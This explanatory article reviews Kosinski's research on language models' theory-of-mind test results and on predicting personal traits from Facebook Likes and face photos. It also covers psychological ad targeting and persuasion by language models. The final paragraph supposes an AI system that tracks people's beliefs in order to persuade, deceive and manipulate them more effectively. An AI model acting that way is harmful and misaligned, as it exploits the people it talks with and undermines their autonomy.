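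LLaMA2-70B had outscored people on the original faux pas test, with a perfect score in all but one run. But the correct answer on that test was always that the speaker didn't know. The researchers therefore wrote new versions in which the remark implied that the speaker did know, or gave no indication either way. People and GPT-4 changed their answers accordingly. LLaMA2-70B did not distinguish between these two versions, and it reported an offensive remark in every story, including those without one. It had passed the original test largely through a bias, whereas GPT-4 had failed despite having the relevant ability.

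Street and colleagues tested language models and people on chains of mental states, such as "I think that you believe that she knows". A chain's order is the number of mental states in it. An ordinary false-belief question is second order, because the person answering counts as one of the minds. The researchers wrote seven new stories about social situations, each with ten true-or-false statements about mental states and ten about facts. Each of 29,259 people in Britain judged one statement. The two best models were GPT-4, tested in January 2024, and Google's Flan-PaLM, tested in February 2023.

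| Order | People | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 93% | 95% | 95% |
| 4 | 82% | 73% | 79% |
| 5 | 98% | 82% | 77% |
| 6 | 82% | 93% | 71% |
| All | 90% | 89% | 84% |

The headline result was GPT-4's higher score than adults at order 6, but that difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4 scored significantly lower than adults at order 5. Each order has only 14 statements, which may be why people did so much better at order 5 than at order 4. The human scores are also based on the majority answer to each statement, so a typical person may well have scored lower. Still, GPT-4 came close to the majority on long chains in stories it had not seen, and such chains are probably rare in its training text. Memorised Sally-Anne stories do not easily explain this. The researchers did not examine how the models reached their answers.

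Models can also be tested as participants in an interaction. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 251 people and 2,099 separate runs of language models play repeated games. In one game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The people and models always played the employee, against a program that tracked their choices and anticipated how they would react to its own. On a scale from 0 to 1, average earnings were 0.545 for people, 0.533 for GPT-5 and 0.371 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's average rose to 0.556 when the researchers told it to predict the employer's move before choosing.

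The other game was rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned at three different depths. GPT-5 beat the human average against all three. Its scores improved as its opponents became more sophisticated, while people's scores fell slightly. The conditions favoured GPT-5, which could read a list of the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people had three seconds and had to rely on memory.

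Sohail and colleagues also compared the choices with mathematical models of different strategies. In the employer game, the strategy that best fitted both people and GPT-5 involved anticipating how one's own moves change the opponent's expectations. A good fit can be misleading evidence of how a player reasons, however. The same strategy best fitted Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash when it had to predict the employer's moves, even though Gemini's predictions were worse than chance. And because the opponents were programs, a player could win by finding regularities in their moves without attributing any beliefs to them. The games meet the request for a radically different kind of task, and GPT-5 did well on them, but they cannot show that it did so by reasoning about minds.

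### Tracing beliefs inside a model

More direct evidence comes from examining a model's internal workings while it answers. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, mainly with Meta's Llama-3-70B, whose internal workings are available to researchers. In their stories, two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob might fill one with beer and Carla another with coffee. The researchers then ask the model what one character believes a container holds. If that character could not have seen it being filled, the right answer is "unknown".

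Prakash and colleagues found that the model labels characters, containers and drinks by order of appearance, so Bob is the first character and beer is the first drink. With each drink, the model stores the labels for its character and container. When a question mentions Carla and her container, the model uses their labels to look back and find the label "second drink", then uses that label to retrieve the word "coffee". The researchers call each of these steps a lookback.

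To check this, they ran the model on two stories and copied its internal activity from the second run into the first. The first story's answer was coffee. The second story reversed the order of the characters and containers and used different drinks, so its answer was tea. Copying activity from late in the computation changed the first story's answer to tea in all 80 cases. Copying it from an earlier stage changed the answer to beer, which was the first drink mentioned in the first story but not the answer to either story. So at that earlier stage, the activity specified that the model should retrieve the first drink, but the model had not yet retrieved the word itself.

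A further lookback handles what the characters can see. In a story where Carla can observe Bob, the model links the two and uses the link to add Bob's actions to what Carla knows. Changing the model's internal activity changed its answer, which is stronger evidence than earlier findings that researchers could read characters' beliefs off that activity, because a model may contain information that it never uses.

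The first two lookbacks fit Melanie Mitchell's view that models keep track of variables in simple stories, since the same method would work for facts that have nothing to do with belief. The lookback for what characters see comes closer to theory of mind, because it updates one character's knowledge according to what that character could observe. But the stories stated who could see whom, so the model did not have to infer this from something like a transparent bag. The experiments also used only stories whose questions the model had answered correctly, so they show how it succeeds but not how often. Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in two other open models and in a separate set of stories about beliefs. Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment on GPT-4 or GPT-5, the models with the most impressive scores, because OpenAI does not give them access to the models' internals.

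## What has Kosinski warned that AI can infer about people, and how sound is the evidence?

Kosinski has warned that computers can infer people's politics, personality and sexual orientation from data that seem to reveal little, such as Facebook Likes and photographs of faces. Good evidence shows that these predictions are more accurate than chance, but they are often wrong about individuals, and researchers disagree about what the face classifiers detect.

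### Facebook Likes

This work began a decade before his tests of language models. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) used data from 58,466 American volunteers who had shared their profiles through a Facebook app called myPersonality. Facebook users click "Like" to show that they approve of a page, such as one about a band, a brand or a joke. Likes were public by default at the time.

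The researchers built a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes. They entered 1 where the person had clicked Like and 0 everywhere else, so about 99.7% of the cells held a zero. They then used singular-value decomposition, a technique that finds columns which tend to go together, to reduce the table to 100 components. Each person now had 100 scores instead of 55,814 ones and zeros. Finally, a regression gave every component a weight. For age, the formula was

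age = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

where the Cs are a person's component scores and α and the βs are numbers that the regression fits to the data. For traits with two categories, a similar weighted sum produced a probability. The researchers fitted the weights on nine-tenths of the volunteers, predicted the traits of the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had a prediction for everyone.

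They reported the two-category results as pairwise accuracy, which is how often a classifier picks the right person when shown one person from each group. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Groups | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| African Americans and Caucasian Americans | 95% |
| Men and women | 93% |
| Gay and straight men | 88% |
| Democrats and Republicans | 85% |
| Christians and Muslims | 82% |
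| Lesbian and straight women | 75% |
| People whose parents had separated before they were 21, and people whose parents had not | 60% |

Personality was harder to predict. Predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.43 for openness to experience, 0.40 for extraversion and 0.17 for satisfaction with life. A correlation of 0.40 means that the predictions account for about 16% of the differences between people. The researchers pointed out that when people took the questionnaire twice, their openness scores correlated at only 0.50, so Likes were nearly as informative as the questionnaire. That is partly because the questionnaire was unreliable. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* summarises a later meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues, which found similar correlations of 0.29 to 0.40 for five personality traits.

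The revealing Likes were often not the obvious ones. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on weaker but more popular signals, such as liking Britney Spears. One of the best predictors of high intelligence was liking curly fries. People can hardly protect their privacy by avoiding certain pages if they don't know which pages reveal a trait.

In 2015, Kosinski, Wu Youyou and David Stillwell compared a model's judgments of people's personalities with judgments by people who knew them. Parker (2015), in *Michal Kosinski*, reported that the model needed 10 Likes to outperform a colleague, 70 to outperform a friend, 150 for a family member and 300 for a spouse. The study measured accuracy by agreement with each person's own answers to a 100-item questionnaire. This somewhat favoured the model, because it had learned from such answers, while the friends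 and relatives filled in a 10-item form.

### Advertising and Cambridge Analytica

In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) tested whether such predictions could be exploited, using three advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. One advertised a beauty retailer to women whose Likes suggested that they were extraverted or introverted. The advertisement for extraverts showed a woman dancing, and the one for introverts had the slogan "Beauty doesn't have to shout." Women who saw the advertisement that matched their personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy something.

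That is a large relative effect on a very rare event. The campaign reached 3.1 million women and led to 390 purchases, with about 15 per 100,000 women shown matching advertisements and 10 per 100,000 shown mismatched ones. Matching made no difference to clicks. In the second campaign, for a crossword app, matching increased installations among people low in openness but not significantly among people high in it. Facebook's system delivered the advertisements and may have shown them to different kinds of people within each audience. The results support a modest effect on sales, but they don't show that the same method can change votes.

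Kosinski never worked for Cambridge Analytica, as Andrews (2018) reported in *The Science Behind Cambridge Analytica*, though he is often thought to have collaborated with it. The political consultancy obtained data on 87 million Facebook users. Kosinski formally complained to Cambridge University about his colleague Aleksandr Kogan's work with the consultancy's parent company, and in 2014 he gave the *Guardian* documents that led to the first press report on its use of data.

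### Sexual orientation from photographs

Kosinski's most disputed study, *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, appeared in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* in 2018. He and Yilun Wang used over 35,000 dating-website pictures of white Americans who had described themselves as gay or straight. An existing face-recognition network converted each picture into a list of numbers, of the kind companies normally compare to check whether two photographs show the same person. Kosinski and Wang trained a classifier to predict sexual orientation from these lists.

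With one picture per person, the classifier's pairwise accuracy was 81% for men and 71% for women. Human judges reached 61% for men. With five pictures, the classifier reached 91% for men and 83% for women.

These figures measure how often the classifier chooses correctly between two people, exactly one of whom is gay, not the share of people it would label correctly. A government or employer scanning a crowd has no guarantee that one of every two people is gay, and most of the crowd is straight. In Kosinski and Wang's example of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, and a classifier with 91% pairwise accuracy, the result depends on how many of the highest-scoring men someone decides to flag.

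| Men flagged | Gay | Straight, wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 30 | 23 | 7 |
| 100 | 47 | 53 |

Using a single photograph of each man would produce many more errors. If the scores of gay and straight men follow two bell curves of equal width, a pairwise accuracy of 81% allows a cut-off that labels about 73% of each group correctly. Among the same 1,000 men, this cut-off would flag 51 of the 70 gay men and 249 of the 930 straight men, so five out of six flagged men would be straight. A stricter cut-off would flag fewer straight men but miss more gay men.

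Kosinski and Wang blurred this distinction themselves when they answered critics who objected that calling every man straight would be right 93% of the time. They agreed that this beats their model's 91%, but the 93% is a share of correct labels and the 91% is a pairwise accuracy. They were right, though, that a classifier can be useful for finding a rare group even if it makes many mistakes.

Kosinski and colleagues noted in 2013 that even an incorrect prediction can threaten someone's freedom or life. Where the law punishes homosexuality, the 249 straight men misclassified as gay would be in danger too.

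### Political orientation from photographs

Kosinski (2021), in *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, applied the same approach to 1,085,795 people in the United States, Canada and Britain. Among American users of a dating website, the classifier correctly distinguished liberals from conservatives in 72% of pairs, whereas people are right about 55% of the time in similar tasks. Among Facebook users, its accuracy was 73%, compared with 66% for predictions from a 100-item personality questionnaire.

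When Kosinski compared only people of the same age, gender and ethnicity, the classifier's accuracy fell by about 3.5 percentage points on average, so it was not just picking out older white men, who are more likely to be conservative in the United States. However, the task was easier than guessing a stranger's politics, because he left out the roughly half of the dating site's users who had chosen an answer such as "centrist" or had said they didn't know.

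Head position alone gave 58% accuracy and emotional expression 57%. Combining both with glasses and facial hair gave only 59%. Kosinski accepted that better measurements of such temporary features might still explain the whole result.

For *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images*, Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2024) therefore took their own photographs of 591 participants, who were recruited at a private university and were mostly in their early twenties. The participants wore black T-shirts, removed jewellery and make-up, shaved off facial hair, tied their hair back and looked straight at the camera with neutral expressions. The researchers adjusted the political scores for age, gender and ethnicity.

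Under these conditions, the algorithm's predictions correlated with political orientation at 0.22, and human raters' at 0.21. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the algorithm would correctly pick the more liberal of two random participants about 57% of the time. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier study's 72%, because that study included only people who had called themselves liberal or conservative. The new model was also trained on far fewer faces, which may have lowered its accuracy.

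The study is the best evidence that faces contain some political information beyond grooming and pose, but the amount is small. To control for ethnicity, research assistants sorted people only into "Caucasian" and "non-Caucasian", so ethnic differences within the second group, about a quarter of the sample, may have contributed to the result. When the researchers applied the model to ordinary photographs of 3,401 politicians, the correlation fell to about 0.13.

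### What do the classifiers detect?

The photographs in the sexual orientation study had none of these controls. In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* (2018), Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell argued that the classifier had probably picked up on grooming, lifestyle and how people photograph themselves. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions and found that straight women wore more eyeshadow than lesbians, gay men wore glasses more often than straight men, and young straight men were more likely to have beards than young gay men.

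They then tried to identify the lesbian in a pair of women using only the survey answers. The eyeshadow question alone gave 63% accuracy. Adding six more questions, on topics such as hair length, lipstick and working outdoors, raised it to 70%, close to the classifier's 71%. This shows that predictions based on presentation can be about as accurate as the classifier's, but not that the classifier relied on presentation. They gave no equivalent figure for men, for whom the classifier was more accurate.

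Kosinski and Wang replied that their network had learned to recognise the same person across different pictures, which should make it ignore temporary features, and that the outline of the face alone gave over 70% accuracy for men. But the outline depends on the camera angle, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggested that straight men tend to hold the camera lower, which makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller. They also cited tests in which Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, could detect a smile from the same network's output 92% of the time, which shows that the network retains some temporary features.

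Two replications have confirmed that a classifier can predict sexual orientation from such photographs, but they have not settled why. In the first, the predictions held up when people deliberately changed their make-up, glasses, facial hair or head position, which counts against the simplest version of the grooming objection. Yet a model also reached 63% for men and 72% for women from blurred pictures, which contain little detail about facial structure. The second replication emphasises presentation in its title, *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022). The political studies leave a similar uncertainty. In 2023, *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs* noted that nobody had yet used heat maps to find which parts of a picture drive those classifications.

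The hormonal explanation has much weaker support than the predictions. Kosinski and Wang observed that gay men's faces were on average slightly more feminine, and lesbians' slightly more masculine. They linked this to the theory that exposure to male hormones in the womb affects both the face and sexual orientation. According to The Conversation, they wrote that the results gave the theory "strong support". Replying later to critics, they denied that the study proved the theory or set out to test it, but they still cited the theory as a reason to trust the classifier.

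That reasoning is close to circular, and some of the evidence has simpler explanations. Kosinski and Wang had suggested that testosterone might explain why the average straight man's face looked darker, but in the survey, straight men were 29% more likely to work outdoors, which could also explain the difference. Gay men in their forties had as much facial hair as straight men, which suggests that fashion matters more than prenatal hormones. The study measured no hormones, so it gives very little support to any account of what causes sexual orientation.

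Critics have also accused Kosinski of reviving physiognomy, the practice of reading character from the face. In 2024, Mel Andrews, Andrew Smart and Abeba Birhane described such research as a return of pseudoscience in machine learning, and Jérémie Sublime made a similar charge. In *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement* (2018), Gelman, Mattson and Simpson objected that such studies strip a social phenomenon of its context in pursuit of scientific precision.

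Kosinski and Wang replied that physiognomy relied on superstition and racist theories, but that modern research supports its main claim, that the face shows character to some extent. They concede too much to physiognomy, because a weak average difference between groups reveals very little about any one person, and a difference in glasses or camera angle reveals nothing about inborn character. Still, calling the approach pseudoscience does not explain why the predictions were accurate.

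### Does the privacy warning survive?

Most of Kosinski's warning holds even if the classifier relies on grooming and glasses rather than hormones or jaw shape. Someone who loses a job after being flagged is harmed either way. Kosinski and Wang argued that many grooming choices are unconscious and that people would find them hard to change. Even Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accepted that the privacy concern remains, though they blamed mass surveillance more than AI.

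But the grooming objection does affect who is at risk. The people in the dating sample had openly stated their orientation. If the classifier relies on signals that openly gay people send, partly on purpose, it may work much less well on people who hide their orientation. The warning is mainly about those people, and neither the dating sample nor the Facebook pictures of openly gay men can show how well the classifier would work on them.

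Kosinski generally defends his work by saying that it exposes a risk in existing tools. For the sexual orientation study, he and Wang used standard software and public pictures, and they pointed to companies that had already patented ways of inferring traits from faces. They said they had thought hard about whether to publish. This defence reasonably answers the charge that they built a new surveillance tool. But officials who see the headline accuracy of 91% may think such tools are far more reliable than they are.

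The European Union now treats the risk as real. Its AI Act bans AI systems that use biometric data, such as faces, to sort individuals by inferring their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban took effect in February 2025 and has exceptions for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data, including in law enforcement. It covers only biometric data, so it does not apply to predictions from Facebook Likes. Kosinski and Wang had doubted that any privacy law would be enough, since hackers and foreign intelligence services would ignore it. They argued that the safety of gay people ultimately depends on human rights and tolerance.

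### Language models and persuasion

Targeted persuasion used to require someone to profile people and write a different message for each type. Language models can do both, as *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) pointed out, and can also converse with each target.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, gave language models 816 people's answers to a questionnaire on five broad personality traits, and asked the models to fill in nine other questionnaires as each person would. The correlations between questionnaires in the models' answers closely matched those in the people's real answers (R² above 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match). That figure reflects how traits are correlated across the group, not how accurately a model predicted any one person. The models also started with a completed personality test, which is much more informative than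 a photograph.

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found that messages ChatGPT had tailored to people's psychological profiles were more influential than messages not tailored this way. Their studies had 1,788 participants in total. The wider evidence is mixed. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) cites research in which targeting political messages had muted effects or worked only under certain conditions.

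In 2018, Kosinski told Andrews that people could defend themselves against psychological targeting by learning how it works. But *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) tested a pop-up warning for political messages that matched a reader's personality suspiciously well, and the targeted messages kept their persuasive advantage.

Kosinski's work on theory of mind extends this concern. He had already told Parker in 2015 that computers able to infer people's traits could become socially skilled, and he later concluded that predicting behaviour requires a model of the mind behind it. A personality profile might show a persuader that someone is anxious or sociable. A system that could also track beliefs, as GPT-4 did in most of his stories, would be able to identify what that person had failed to notice and which falsehood they were ready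 to accept. Kosinski worries that such a system could persuade, deceive and manipulate people more effectively. The advertising and ChatGPT experiments do not test this directly, because they matched messages to people's psychological profiles rather than to their beliefs at the time.
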